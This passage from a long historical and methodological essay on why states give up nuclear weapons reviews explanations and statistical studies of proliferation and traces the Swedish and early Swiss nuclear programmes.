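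But Qaddafi had not handed power to a new coalition. An earlier attempt at liberalisation had failed, and few Libyan planners now wanted deep reform. The Washington Institute finds that Qaddafi kept relying on an "old guard" that obstructed economic change after the agreement, and Ghanem lost his post in 2006. The evidence suggests that Qaddafi wanted foreign investment and an end to isolation while keeping the same people in charge. Solingen can treat this as a partial opening, but the boldest claim then depends on how little opening is enough.

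The weakness of Libya's programme makes the case harder to interpret. The Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb* describes the programme as a series of initiatives that collapsed, largely because the Libyan state was too weak to carry them out. Some officials said in interviews that the programme had not amounted to much and that Libya had made a good bargain. Others, including Qaddafi's son Saif al-Islam, insisted that it had been serious. If the first group was right, Qaddafi gave up little, and persuading him would not have required a powerful business coalition.

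The economic return disappointed Gaddafi. Stimson Center's *Lessons from Libya's Nuclear Disarmament 20 Years On* (2023) attributes this partly to the slow easing of US trade restrictions and the obstacles to Libya's plans for civilian nuclear power. During the 2011 uprising, his son Saif al-Islam told Russian television that Libya's experience was "a good lesson for anybody". Rebels with direct support from the United States and NATO overthrew and killed Gaddafi that year. Leaders considering a similar exchange can now see that trade and investment may arrive slowly and will not protect a ruler whom foreign governments decide to help remove.

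## How the explanations can be told apart

Qaddafi's decision to give up his weapons programme fits more than one explanation, so knowing that Libya disarmed is not enough to choose between them. But each explanation also has implications that historians can check, such as when a government would change its mind and which officials would press it to do so.

| Explanation | When renunciation comes | Who pushes for it | Arguments in private papers | What happens if circumstances change |
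|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Security and outside pressure** | Soon after a threat fades, an ally offers firmer protection, or a foreign government makes a threat or an offer | Defence and foreign ministries, and foreign governments | Enemies' strength, the ally's reliability, the aid or fuel the country could lose | Interest in the bomb revives when the threat grows, the ally leaves or the pressure stops |
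| **Norm against acquiring the bomb** | As the norm gains ground abroad or among voters, even if threats stay the same | Diplomats, campaigners and political parties | Past promises, reputation, how a respectable country behaves | Persuaded officials hold firm; officials who only sought approval reconsider once it stops |
| **Leader's idea of the nation** | With a change of leader, while enemies and allies stay the same | The leader and a few advisers | The nation's rank, and whether it can stand alone against its rival | A new leader can reverse the policy quickly; rewards and penalties mostly change its pace |
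| **Outward-looking coalition** | As the government opens the economy | Finance ministry, central bank, exporters and banks | Loans, investors, export markets and the budget | Restraint usually survives a growing threat, but weakens if protectionists take power |

Timing is easy to check, but it is rarely enough to choose between two explanations. A government that opens its economy often mends relations with a powerful ally in the same few years, partly because it wants the ally's loans.

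Evidence about who pushed for restraint is better, provided the historian allows for what officials in each ministry would argue anyway. Finance officials, for example, can be expected to write about loans. If they recommended the NPT as a way to reassure lenders, the cabinet could have considered the argument, but it may not have persuaded anyone. The same argument from a general would be much stronger evidence that concern about lenders influenced the decision, as would minutes showing that the cabinet heard the argument and then overruled the defence minister.

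Outside pressure and economic interest are the hardest pair to separate. Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) argues that a nuclear power programme makes a country more vulnerable to sanctions. An energy minister who wants to join the NPT to protect fuel imports is therefore both giving in to foreign suppliers and defending a domestic industry. Documents from before the suppliers made any threat are the most useful, because only a domestic interest would explain why a minister already wanted to join.

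The last column offers the strongest test in principle, but a state that has closed its laboratories and joined the treaty would find it very hard to start again. If it holds back when an old enemy returns, the security explanation may still be right about the original decision, because the government may want a bomb but find it too late or too difficult to build one. A return to weapons work is therefore more informative than continued restraint.

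### When several causes were each enough

Renunciation is overdetermined when each of several causes would have been enough to produce it. For example, a state might make peace with its main enemy, elect a reforming government and receive an ultimatum from its only supplier of reactor fuel, all in a single year, and then join the NPT. A historian might prove that the ultimatum frightened the cabinet, but the state would probably have joined without the ultimatum.

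Causes that work only in combination pose a different problem. American threats may have stopped South Korea's reprocessing plant in 1976 only because France was also backing away from the sale. If so, the plant would have gone ahead without the threats, or without the French doubts. The distinction affects whether restraint lasts, because a state that needs all three of its reasons to abstain will reconsider when it loses one, while a state with three sufficient reasons can lose two and still abstain.

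Nobody can rerun a decision with one cause removed, so researchers look for cases in which the proposed causes favored different decisions. In Japan during the Nixon years, for example, doubts about the US alliance favored building a bomb, while the country's economic strategy favored renouncing it. Researchers can also ask what determined the timing or terms of a renunciation. Even if a state would have renounced the bomb without a supplier's ultimatum, the ultimatum may explain why parliament voted in March and not three years later, or why the government dropped a reservation it had wanted to attach to the treaty.

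### Why public statements favour security

Leaders with different motives have reason to give the same public explanation. A prime minister who gave way to a supplier will not want to say so, because it looks weak and may invite more demands. One who wanted to please foreign lenders risks being accused of selling out the country by admitting it. One who wanted to close an expensive institute run by political opponents can hardly claim that motive served the national interest. All three can say that the country is safer without the bomb, which almost every voter would like to be true.

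Bargaining has a similar effect, since a government that hopes to receive a guarantee or aid for its restraint has reason to talk about the dangers it faces, and perhaps to exaggerate them. Governments also hide their earlier interest in the bomb. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an essay from a Washington research centre, points out that states that had planned to build a weapon can avoid suspicion by looking as if they never wanted one.

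A speech about security is roughly as likely whichever explanation is correct, so it does little to favour any of them. An embarrassing admission is stronger evidence. The South Korean ambassador's private remark in 1975 that his government might have to cancel its French plant is better evidence of pressure than a dozen speeches.

Private papers are also biased, though less so. Officials write them to win arguments, so an official who thinks only security arguments will persuade the cabinet may write about security even when their own reasons are different.

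### An invented example

This invented case shows how a historian might weigh two documents. A government has ratified the NPT, and the historian starts with odds of 1 to 1 on whether an outward-looking coalition or outside pressure was responsible.

In the archive, the historian finds finance ministry papers urging ratification to reassure foreign investors. The probability of finding such papers is 0.6 if the coalition was responsible and 0.2 if pressure was. They are three times as likely under the coalition explanation, so the odds move from even to 3 to 1 in its favour, a probability of 75 per cent.

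Then another archive yields an ultimatum from the country's reactor supplier, dated just before the decision. The probability of finding this is 0.9 if pressure was responsible and 0.3 if the coalition was. Multiplying the starting odds by the two ratios gives:

1 × (0.6 ÷ 0.2) × (0.3 ÷ 0.9) = 1 × 3 × ⅓ = 1

The odds are even again. Both documents are genuine and relevant, and either one alone would have convinced many readers. A historian would have published a confident case for the coalition after reading only the finance ministry's files, or against it after reading only the supplier's.

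The multiplication is valid only if, under each explanation, finding one document does not make the other more likely. This would not hold if finance officials wrote about investors because news of the ultimatum had alarmed investors. The finance officials' papers would then be nearly as likely under the pressure explanation as under the coalition explanation, and the final odds would favour pressure.

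The calculation also assumes that only one cause was at work. Suppose the historian adds a third possibility, that both were, and gives the investor papers a probability of 0.6 and the ultimatum 0.9 in that case. The probability of finding both documents is then 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.54. With the coalition alone it is 0.6 × 0.3, or 0.18, and with pressure alone it is 0.2 × 0.9, also 0.18. If the three possibilities began equally likely, the historian should now give 60 per cent to both causes and 20 per cent to each of the others. The documents therefore make it more likely that both causes were at work, but they cannot show whether either would have been enough without the other.

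To break the tie, the historian needs evidence that is more likely under one explanation than the other. Suppose the supplier withdrew its ultimatum a month before the vote and parliament ratified the treaty anyway. If this is four times as likely under the coalition explanation as under the other original explanation, the odds become 4 to 1 in favor of the coalition explanation.

### Openness, trade and democracy

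Statistical studies compare many countries over many years, so the accidents of any one country should matter less. In *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, Singh and Way (2004) assembled a data set that separates exploring the nuclear option, pursuing a weapon and acquiring one. They analysed it partly with hazard models, which estimate the chance that a country that has not yet taken a step will take it in a given year. Moving towards the bomb was strongly associated with the level of economic development, external threats, the lack of a great power's security guarantee, and weak integration into the world economy.

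Singh and Way's results on threats and guarantees favour the security explanation, while their result on integration is what Solingen would expect, so their study gives some support to both explanations.

The result on integration is also weaker support for Solingen than it looks. Researchers usually measure integration by trade relative to the size of the economy, while Solingen's argument is about whether the people in power want to open the economy. In *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies* (posted 2023), Solingen and Malnight point out that President Park adopted his export strategy in 1964, when South Korea traded very little. A rise in trade can also strengthen the groups that resent it. This is a sound objection to using trade figures to refute the theory, but it also means that trade figures consistent with the theory are only weak support for it.

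Jo and Gartzke, in the 2006 codebook to their *Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, divide proliferation into two stages, having a weapons programme and having weapons. In the article (2007), they found that democracy had a negligible effect on either and concluded that claims about domestic politics were "much exaggerated". Singh and Way had also found no clear effect of democracy or democratisation. Matthew Kroenig, however, found in 2009 that democracies were somewhat more likely to proliferate, and suggested that their governments face more pressure from voters and interest groups who favour nuclear development.

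### Personal rule

*Making it Personal* (Way and Weeks 2012), a draft of an article published in 2014, argues that these researchers compared the wrong groups, because dictatorships differ greatly. A military junta or a ruling party can remove its leader, but personalist dictators control the army, the party and the security services, and nobody in the government can block their decisions.

Way and Weeks think such rulers have stronger motives to want the bomb and face fewer obstacles to getting it. These rulers are tempting targets for foreign intervention, and they are afraid to build a competent army because its officers might overthrow them. A nuclear programme puts military power in the hands of scientists, who are less likely to lead a coup.

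Way and Weeks identified these rulers using eight questions, including whether the leader personally controlled the security forces and whether high office depended on the leader's favour. They then compared regimes year by year from 1946 to 2009. Researchers disagree about when weapons programmes began and ended, so Way and Weeks ran every analysis twice, once with Singh and Way's dates and once with Jo and Gartzke's.

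| | Singh and Way's dates | Jo and Gartzke's dates |
|---|---|---|
| Years in which personalist regimes pursued the bomb | 7.0% | 5.4% |
| Years in which other regimes did | 2.1% | 2.7% |
| Odds for personalist regimes relative to others, after adjustment | 4.95 times | 6.11 times |
| Programme starts in the data | 17 | 15 |

The adjusted odds come from models that exclude countries with very small economies and control for military resources, income per person and the number of neighbouring countries. Odds are not the same as probabilities. If other regimes had a 2 per cent chance of pursuing the bomb in a given year, odds 4.95 times as high would mean a chance of about 9 per cent.

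Personalist regimes might have reached these totals only because their programmes were slow. Libya spent 33 years on its programme by Singh and Way's dates and never got a bomb. Way and Weeks therefore analysed programme starts separately, and in one version personalist regimes were about two and a half times as likely as others to start a programme in a given year. The p-values in this analysis ranged from 0.023 to 0.089, which is reasonable but not overwhelming evidence given how few starts there were to study.

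The finding is strong evidence against the view that domestic institutions make no difference, but it does not show which of the explanations based on factors inside the state is right. Hymans could say that a ruler without rivals is free to act on a private idea of the nation. Solingen could say that such a ruler can ignore a finance minister. Way and Weeks's own argument is partly about security, though the ruler's security and not necessarily the country's.

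The study also explains who seeks the bomb better than who gives it up. Qaddafi was a personalist dictator both when Libya sought nuclear weapons in 1970 and when it renounced them in 2003. The models that include income per person omit the years after 2000 for lack of data, so they leave out Libya's renunciation and North Korea's acquisition of the bomb.

### What to hold constant

Way and Weeks left alliances and past conflicts out of their main models because personal rule may itself lead a country into more disputes. If it does, a study that compares only countries with equal numbers of disputes will misjudge the effect of personal rule. They compare the problem to measuring how education affects earnings. Education leads people into better-paid occupations, so comparing only people in the same occupation misses part of its effect. They used the number of neighbouring states to represent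 danger instead, since a dictator cannot easily change that. When they added the usual measures of conflict, the effect of personal rule remained.

The same difficulty affects any comparison of Solingen's explanation with the security explanation. An outward-looking government may stay close to the United States because it needs American markets and loans. If so, a statistician who holds alliances constant will underestimate the coalition's influence. But if an alliance makes an export strategy possible, a statistician who ignores alliances will attribute the effects of American protection to the coalition. South Korea had been a US ally for about ten years when Park adopted his export strategy, so the strategy cannot explain why the alliance began, though it may help explain why Park's government kept it. Statistics cannot separate the two effects without evidence from each country's history.

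Leaders' backgrounds avoid some of this trouble because they are fixed before a leader takes office. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Rebel With A Bomb* (2015), the main finding of Fuhrmann and Horowitz's *When Leaders Matter* (2013) is that former rebels are more likely to want nuclear weapons. This supports Hymans's general claim that it matters who is in charge, and it does not depend on interpreting speeches. However, a rebel past is not the same as fear and pride, and former rebels may also come to power more often in countries with dangerous neighbours or weak institutions.

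### Studies of states that gave up

Most of these researchers tried to explain why states start programmes, and those reasons may differ from the reasons for stopping or never starting. Müller and Schmidt (2010), in *The Little Known Story of De-Proliferation*, asked why states gave up nuclear weapon activities. They compared renunciation with one factor at a time, which is a sensible start with so few states but cannot separate factors that tend to occur together. For example, if democracies renounce the bomb more often, the reason might be elections, or that many democracies are American allies with open economies.

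Mattiacci and Jones instead used a multistate model, in which a country can move forwards or backwards between having no programme, pursuing a weapon and possessing one. They found that latent capability makes both pursuit and acquisition more likely, so a study of restraint has to compare states with similar capabilities.

### How well the usual variables predict

In 2016 Mark Bell examined 31 variables from the statistical literature and found that none consistently explained or predicted proliferation. Solingen and Malnight's reply to Bell describes the three methods he used. In extreme bounds analysis, the researcher tests a variable in many combinations with others to see whether its apparent effect holds. In cross-validation, the researcher fits a model to some of the cases and uses it to predict the rest. Random forests divide the data repeatedly to find complicated patterns that a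 standard model would miss.

Many variables looked important only in some combinations. The models poorly predicted cases left out of them, and the elaborate models did little better than an extremely simple one. Bell did not conclude that the variables have no effect. A threat may influence a government only through its leaders' perceptions, and a crude measure of the threat would then miss most of its influence.

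Solingen and Malnight accept most of this criticism. They note that the 31 variables did not include the strength of coalitions seeking economic openness, and argue that careful comparison of countries has already linked renunciation since the 1970s to decisions to embrace the world economy. Bell did not refute the coalition explanation, but also did not test it alongside its competitors.

In *The Changing Face of Nuclear Proliferation*, Jeffrey Kaplow (2024) later investigated one reason for the poor predictions. He built models from one period's data and tested them on other periods, repeating this with a moving window across the nuclear age. He found that the factors that lead to proliferation have changed over time, so a single estimate for all the years since 1945 may be an average that describes no period well. This supports Solingen's decision to consider only choices made after the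 NPT took effect. Way and Weeks found no sign that the effect of personal rule changed over time, but with at most 17 starts, their test would probably have missed all but a large change.

Better forecasting may not help much in choosing between explanations. Kaplow and Gartzke (2016) used statistical learning to test how accurately different theories predict cases outside the original data. *Integrating Econometrics and Artificial Intelligence to Assess the Impact of Trade* (Lee, Lim and Yim 2026) combines public trade data with machine learning and older econometric methods to assess the proliferation risk of nuclear power programmes. Such work could give useful warnings, but trade records show what a country buys and sells, and researchers would still need other evidence to learn which groups keep its government in power.

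### Would treaty members have abstained anyway?

NPT members pursue nuclear weapons less often than other states, but the states that joined may have been those that did not want the weapons. Some members never wanted them and gave up nothing by joining. Others had plans for them and joined reluctantly under pressure, and inspections and sanctions then hindered them. In still others, one government ratified the treaty and a later one with nuclear ambitions found it too risky to leave. Membership alone does not show which of these happened. Of thirteen statistical studies of the treaty, six found that members proliferated less, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

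Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to address this problem in 2016. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in each year, then compared members with non-members that had been about equally likely to join. CSIS reports that they estimated the yearly probability of pursuing the bomb at 6.65 per cent for non-members and 1.14 per cent for members.

This is the best statistical evidence that the treaty itself restrains states. But matching can account only for what researchers can observe, so it can miss a government's secret wish for a bomb. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that such a hidden factor would have to be quite large to reverse their result. Even if they are right, their estimate doesn't show why states obey the treaty, which could work through inspections, fear of penalties, a norm, or stronger arguments for campaigners at home.

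In another study, *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Security Institutions*, Kaplow (2022) used data on weapons programmes from 1968 to 2010 and found that members were more likely to pursue the bomb when there had been more violations in recent years. Kaplow concludes that each member complies only if others do. Officials who had stopped wanting the bomb should be less sensitive to cheating elsewhere, so the finding counts somewhat against persuasion as the main reason for compliance. It is compatible with both conformity and concern about security, since a neighbour's violation weakens the social rule and may also create a threat.

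### Few cases and disputed dates

A study can include thousands of yearly observations and still depend on the 15 or 17 occasions when a state began a weapons programme. Changing the dates of a few of them can change the result, and researchers have to work out those dates from incomplete records of secret work. Singh and Way put the start of South Africa's programme in 1974, and Jo and Gartzke in 1971. The choice of year affects which threats, leaders and economic policies appear to have come before the decision.

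Measures of security involve similar judgements. Monteiro and Debs at least explain theirs country by country in the appendix to *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* (2014), so readers can check their reasons. The judgements behind a trade ratio or an index of democracy are harder to check.

Researchers also disagree about how much activity counts as a weapons programme. An updated version of Singh and Way's data lists Egypt as pursuing the bomb from 1965 to 1974, while Jo and Gartzke record no Egyptian programme. Singh and Way list Switzerland only as having explored the option, and Jo and Gartzke do not count it as having had a full programme. Jo and Gartzke count Sweden as having had one, but Singh and Way place it below that level.

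## Sweden: did public and party opposition end the programme?

The data sets may disagree about Sweden because its government never decided to build a bomb but also avoided ruling one out for more than ten years. Scientists worked on the question from 1945, politicians argued about it openly from 1954, and historians can now follow both in declassified files. Jonter (2010), in *The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945-1968*, concludes that by 1968 Sweden could have produced nuclear weapons within a few years. He gives four reasons it did not: growing public opposition, a conflict between civilian nuclear power and the weapons option, US policy, and stronger international norms.

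### A weapons option inside a power programme

Eleven days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the supreme commander's representative asked the new Swedish National Defence Research Institute (FOA) for a report on the atomic bomb. FOA's first full study, in 1948, was optimistic. Sweden had capable scientists and large deposits of low-grade uranium. In 1949 FOA agreed to work with AB Atomenergi, a company the government had already set up to develop civilian nuclear power. FOA would study weapons, and the company would build reactors and a reprocessing plant that could supply the plutonium.

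Both wanted to avoid foreign suppliers, so they chose the "Swedish line" of heavy-water reactors running on Swedish natural uranium. Parliament could therefore pay for much of what a bomb required before deciding whether it wanted one. Heavy water was the weak point, because Norway could sell some but could not guarantee enough, and Sweden never built the plant it planned at Ljungaverk.

Jonter (2001) used FOA's files in *Sweden and the Bomb* to trace how the plans developed. In November 1955 the physicist Torsten Magnusson described a weapon weighing about 100 kilograms, with 6 kilograms of plutonium, that would fit in a missile or a torpedo. Production of three a year would cost 250 million kronor to set up and 30 million a year to run. The first weapon would take eight to ten years, or perhaps six if the government hurried. Jonter dates Sweden's latent capability to this study, two years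 earlier than most writers do. That seems too early, since a country six years from its first weapon could not build one quickly.

FOA's eventual goal was 100 tactical weapons, intended mainly for use against an invading force.

### A prime minister who kept postponing

Until the mid-1950s only a small circle of politicians, officers and scientists discussed these plans. The commander-in-chief, Nils Swedlund, made the question public in 1954 with a report calling for Swedish nuclear weapons. Supporters argued that a neutral country outside NATO needed them to deter the Soviet Union. The Conservatives agreed, the Liberals were sympathetic but uncommitted, and the Centre Party had no position. The governing Social Democrats were divided.

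Tage Erlander, the Social Democratic prime minister from 1946 to 1969, had studied physics and at first favoured a Swedish bomb. Jonter (2019), in *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb*, describes how Erlander tried to hold his party together. In February 1956 he asked the party's board to put off the decision until 1958, because the scientists did not yet know enough and a Swedish bomb could upset the disarmament talks between the superpowers. The delay would give opponents time to campaign but would set supporters back very little, since Sweden was years away from having the plutonium either way.

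The board agreed, but Inga Thorsson, who led the party's women's federation, announced that the federation would oppose the bomb publicly. She and Ulla Lindström, a cabinet minister, walked out of the meeting.

By 1958 FOA had prepared two programmes for parliament to choose between. The "device programme" would develop a weapon and produce a prototype in 1966, with 395 staff and about 120 million kronor from 1959 to 1965. The "protection programme" would study how to defend the country against nuclear attack, with 283 staff and 100 million kronor. The government recommended the protection programme, and parliament approved it in July. The Liberals and the Centre Party agreed that a final decision would be premature. Even the Conservatives, who wanted the bomb, did not insist on a vote.

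That December Erlander announced a party committee with members from both sides. A year later it recommended waiting until at least the mid-1960s, when international developments would show whether Sweden could be safe without nuclear weapons.

### What counted as protection research

The two programmes would have cost nearly the same, probably because much of the work overlapped. Planning defences against a bomb requires knowing how it behaves, and that knowledge also helps in designing one. The party committee accepted this but ruled out research aimed directly at manufacture. In 1960 the government went further and told FOA not to produce basic technical and economic information for making or testing weapons.

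Yet in the spring and summer of 1960 AB Atomenergi completed reports for FOA on producing weapons-grade plutonium, including costs and staffing. FOA told the head of the army that a 15-centimetre gun could fire a nuclear shell. In February 1962 another group, with FOA closely involved, calculated for the supreme commander how much 100 weapons would cost.

A public controversy over whether this broke the rules began in 1985, when the journalist Christer Larsson accused a small circle of misleading parliament and part of the government. Olof Forssberg, a senior lawyer at the defence ministry, investigated and found that FOA had always stayed within its instructions. Jonter rejects Larsson's wider accusations but concludes that FOA overstepped the limits at least a couple of times, and that the government had adopted the term "protection research" to avoid criticism.

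Forssberg and Jonter disagree more about what the rules allowed than about the purpose of the research. Like Jonter, Forssberg accepted that one purpose of the research until 1968 was to keep open the option of making Swedish nuclear weapons. So in its first years, the postponement let scientists continue working towards a bomb and spared Erlander a vote that might have split his party.

### The campaign against the bomb

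Erlander took no public side, which left opponents of the bomb within his party free to campaign. Thorsson organised local meetings. In 1958 twenty-one authors, academics and church leaders signed a petition that led to the Action Network Against Swedish Nuclear Weapons (AMSA). AMSA sent well-known academics and cultural figures to give talks, and barred communists from speaking so that its opponents could not use their involvement to discredit it. Trade unions, churches and temperance societies also publicly opposed the bomb. Swedish newspapers and magazines published nearly 3,000 articles on the question between 1954 and 1959.

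A later organisation continued the protests from 1961 to 1967. *The Swedish Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, 1961–1967* (Gustafsson and Ericsson, 2025) describes how the organisation commemorated nuclear explosions and presented the campaigner as a "desperate man" who had to act directly against weapons testing and research.

In 1957, 40 per cent of Swedes supported a Swedish bomb, 36 per cent opposed it and 24 per cent were unsure. By 1965, 17 per cent supported it and 69 per cent opposed it. According to Jonter's chapter in Lottaz and Iwama's *Neutral Europe and the Creation of the Nonproliferation Regime* (2024), Alva Myrdal, the minister for disarmament, told parliament in December 1969 that most Swedes had favoured the bomb in the late 1950s, and that by 1967, 73 per cent were against it and 19 per cent for it. The 1957 poll had found more supporters than opponents, but not a majority,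 so Myrdal may have had other polls in mind or may have overstated the change. On either account, support fell by more than half in about ten years.

The polls cannot show who changed people's minds. Cole (1996), in *Atomic Bombast*, gives much of the credit to politicians. Swedish leaders spoke so often about disarmament and neutrality that voters came to think nuclear weapons did not suit a peaceful country, and the leaders then feared the political consequences of building them. But Thorsson's federation was already campaigning in 1956, several years before disarmament became a government priority, so official speeches did not start the opposition, though they may have helped it grow.

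Myrdal told parliament that military experts had also come to doubt the value of a Swedish bomb, because the superpowers were building arsenals that small states could hardly match. These doubts may have influenced some voters as much as the campaigners did.

The timing also limits how much public opinion can explain. The bomb's opponents were not yet a majority of the public when Erlander first postponed the decision, or when parliament chose protection research in 1958. A determined minority in Erlander's own party constrained him.

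### Disarmament becomes government policy

The foreign minister, Östen Undén, was the most powerful opponent inside the government. He argued that a Swedish bomb might provoke the Soviet Union into a preventive nuclear strike. In January 1957, Sweden joined the UN Security Council and proposed a pause in nuclear testing.

Erlander began to have doubts that year. In 1961 he told Undén that he now thought nuclear weapons would make Sweden more vulnerable. He said this in private, though to the colleague most likely to welcome it. His change of mind looks like persuasion in Rublee's sense, but the reason he gave was the country's safety, not what a respectable state should do.

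The two men replaced the weapons option with a campaign for international disarmament. Undén proposed a club of states that would promise not to make, acquire or store nuclear weapons. In December 1961, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution based on his plan. Myrdal, a sociologist and diplomat, led the Swedish delegation to the new disarmament committee in Geneva from 1962. *The Woman inside the Negotiations* (Herman, 1998) describes the powerful antinuclear women's movement that supported her.

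The United States had proposed Sweden for the Geneva committee, partly because it expected an international role to strengthen opponents of the bomb inside Sweden. US influence is therefore hard to separate from Swedish domestic politics.

In August 1963 the government had to decide whether to sign the treaty banning all but underground nuclear tests. The military leadership objected that signing would reduce Sweden's freedom to build a bomb. The new Conservative leader, Gunnar Heckscher, supported the treaty anyway, though some Conservative members of parliament argued that it still allowed Sweden to acquire nuclear weapons later. The Conservatives had been the only large party that firmly backed a Swedish bomb, and the bomb's supporters could no longer count on them.

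### Fuel, missiles and budgets

While opinion was changing, the Swedish line of heavy-water reactors was becoming too expensive. At the end of the 1950s the United States lowered the price of enriched uranium, which made light-water reactors cheaper to run than heavy-water ones. Buyers of the uranium had to promise not to use it for weapons. By the mid-1960s Sweden had turned to light water. The heavy-water reactor at Ågesta, near Stockholm, operated only for civilian purposes, and the one at Marviken never went into service.

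Even before this change, the link with civilian power had made the weapons option dependent on foreign suppliers. In 1961 the supreme commander's planners calculated that Ågesta could supply plutonium for about two weapons a year. But it would first need different heavy water, because using the 26 tons from the United States would violate a 1956 agreement. A weapons programme would also need a reprocessing plant, and the civilian engineers were in no hurry to build one because they expected to use a shared European plant in Belgium.

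The armed forces depended on the United States too. In the late 1950s Sweden received permission to buy and manufacture American missiles, and by 1960 the US government firmly opposed a Swedish bomb. Jonter argues that relying on these missiles gave the Americans influence over Swedish nuclear policy. He does not describe an explicit threat to withhold them, so the pressure was less direct than it later was on South Korea.

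American protection may also have made the bomb seem less necessary. In April 1960 a US National Security Council paper stated that the United States should be prepared to help Sweden against a Soviet attack, as part of a NATO or UN response. Historians have found no evidence that anyone told the Swedish government. Jonter nevertheless thinks that Swedish commanders noticed a change in American attitudes and concluded that US nuclear weapons now protected Sweden. Debs and Monteiro's account of Sweden depends on this belief, but the evidence for it is rather weak, because Jonter says only that the commanders "seem" to have held it.

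The evidence of quarrels over money is better. The army and navy expected the air force to receive most of the funds for nuclear weapons and feared for their own budgets. The air force worried that a nuclear programme would take money from its new fighter aircraft. Swedish planners were also reconsidering how useful the bomb would be, because the Kennedy administration was moving away from the threat of massive nuclear retaliation at the start of a war. In 1965 the commander-in-chief called the nuclear decision a political matter and asked only for research funds.

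Cole argues that Sweden could not afford a welfare state, strong conventional forces and nuclear weapons together. But the group that reported in 1962 put the cost of 100 weapons at between 1.1 and 2 billion kronor, or about 5 per cent of the defence budget if Sweden built them over ten years and 2.7 per cent over fifteen. The group favoured acquiring the bomb, so its figures may be too low. Even so, they suggest that Sweden could have paid for the weapons, and that the harder problem was deciding which service would give something up.

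### What the delay changed

By 1965 almost everything favoured renunciation, so the final decision cannot show which cause mattered most. The earlier decisions are more informative. When Erlander persuaded his party to wait in 1956, the United States had not yet cut its fuel prices or adopted a firm policy against a Swedish bomb, and the armed services all still wanted one. The obvious reason for delay was the split in his party. Without it, he might have joined the Conservatives and some Liberals in approving the device programme in 1958.

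A Swedish government that had committed its prestige and money to a weapon would have been harder to dissuade than one still deciding. Approval would not have guaranteed a bomb, however, because Sweden would still have needed heavy water free of foreign conditions, and the United States might have threatened to withhold missiles or fuel.

According to a review in Connections, an online history forum, Jonter's 2016 book *The Key to Nuclear Restraint* argues that combining the weapons project with civilian power gave the United States influence over it, and that the politicians' hesitation gave public opposition time to form. Jonter also finds it hard to imagine that Sweden would have changed course without Erlander's skilful management. *How Sweden almost became a nuclear-armed state* (Habtom, 2022) puts more weight on technical limitations and doubts about the bomb's deterrent value, while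 also citing the change in politics.

These causes probably worked only in combination. As long as the plutonium was going to come from power reactors, Sweden could prepare for a bomb without openly choosing one. Once cheap American fuel had turned the power programme to light water, a bomb would need its own reactor. That was technically possible, and in January 1958 AB Atomenergi had even judged a weapons-only reactor to be cheaper and simpler than a dual-purpose one. But no government could present such a reactor as part of an electricity programme. It would have had to ask parliament for a bomb, which was politically very difficult when most voters were against one.

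Delay also favoured the opponents, because supporters of the bomb needed a majority for an expensive new programme and opponents needed only to prevent a decision. Meanwhile, slow progress on the civilian reactors set the work back. In 1958 FOA had expected a prototype in 1966, but by 1962 the first weapon was not expected until 1972.

However, the delay gained by the bomb's opponents in Erlander's party could also have ended with Sweden building one. FOA was learning how to make a bomb throughout these years, and both the party committee of 1959 and the group of 1962 wanted the question to be settled by international events, which the opponents could not control. If relations with the Soviet Union had become much worse, or several other small states had acquired nuclear weapons, the years of research would have helped Sweden to build its own.

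### A treaty with a way back

In the negotiations over the NPT, Myrdal and Torsten Nilsson, who had succeeded Undén as foreign minister, used the unfinished weapons option to bargain, warning that Sweden might have to build a bomb if the nuclear powers refused to disarm. The whole Social Democratic leadership had supported disarmament since at least 1963, so the warning was probably more a negotiating position than a plan. Myrdal wanted to combine the treaty with a complete ban on nuclear tests and an end to the production of weapons material. Sweden had to settle for the promise of disarmament negotiations.

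In May 1968 the government said in a defence bill that acquiring nuclear weapons was not in Sweden's interest, and nobody in the parliamentary debate argued for them. But the government added that the question might look different if such weapons became normal equipment for small countries. Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty that August. It still had no reprocessing plant, too little heavy water and no finished system for delivering a bomb. Cole calls the decision a moratorium, which fits the bill's wording, although reversing it would have meant breaking with a foreign policy that Sweden had spent years building.

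That policy had also changed how Swedes saw their country. In the Wilson Center's *Gendering Nuclear Disarmament*, Emma Rosengren, who studies gender and international relations, asks how a "real man" could support giving up nuclear weapons when they are commonly associated with masculine strength. According to her Stockholm University profile, her answer for Sweden is that the country remade a white, masculine image of itself through giving up nuclear weapons and working for disarmament.

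Technical skill was an important part of this image. Scientists trained in the weapons programme advised Myrdal's delegation on detecting underground nuclear tests, and in 1969 FOA opened a station at Hagfors to record them. Jonter, Rosengren and colleagues (2024), in *NATO and Nuclear Disarmament*, argue that this emphasis on expertise made disarmament compatible with national pride in science and technology. Sweden could see itself as an advanced country with a duty to help less developed neutral states, even without a bomb.

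This identity better explains why Sweden kept to its decision than why Erlander first postponed making one. It took shape mostly in the 1960s, when he was already turning against the bomb. Neutrality and scientific ability had also been arguments for building nuclear weapons in the 1950s, so neither required Sweden to renounce them.

When parliament debated ratifying the treaty in December 1969, the motions from the opposition parties called for more disarmament. The Liberal Hans Lindblad wanted Sweden to leave the treaty if the nuclear powers did not clarify their commitment at its first review conference, and the Conservatives, who had once campaigned for a Swedish bomb, proposed something similar. Parliament rejected both motions, and Sweden ratified the treaty in January 1970.

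## Switzerland: voters kept the nuclear option and the government gave it up

In 1962 and 1963, Swiss voters rejected by wide margins two proposals to restrict their government's freedom to acquire nuclear weapons. The government signed the NPT anyway in 1969. Like Sweden, Switzerland was a rich, neutral democracy, so comparing the two helps to show whether restraint requires public opposition like Sweden's.

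### A declaration in favour of the bomb

Nine days after the bombing of Hiroshima, a senior Swiss officer asked the defence minister, Karl Kobelt, to have the atomic bomb studied for the country's defence. The government set up a commission under the physicist Paul Scherrer, and in confidential guidelines of February 1946 Kobelt told it to try to develop a Swiss bomb, according to the Swiss National Museum's *The Swiss atomic bomb*. But he told parliament that the government had no plans for nuclear weapons.

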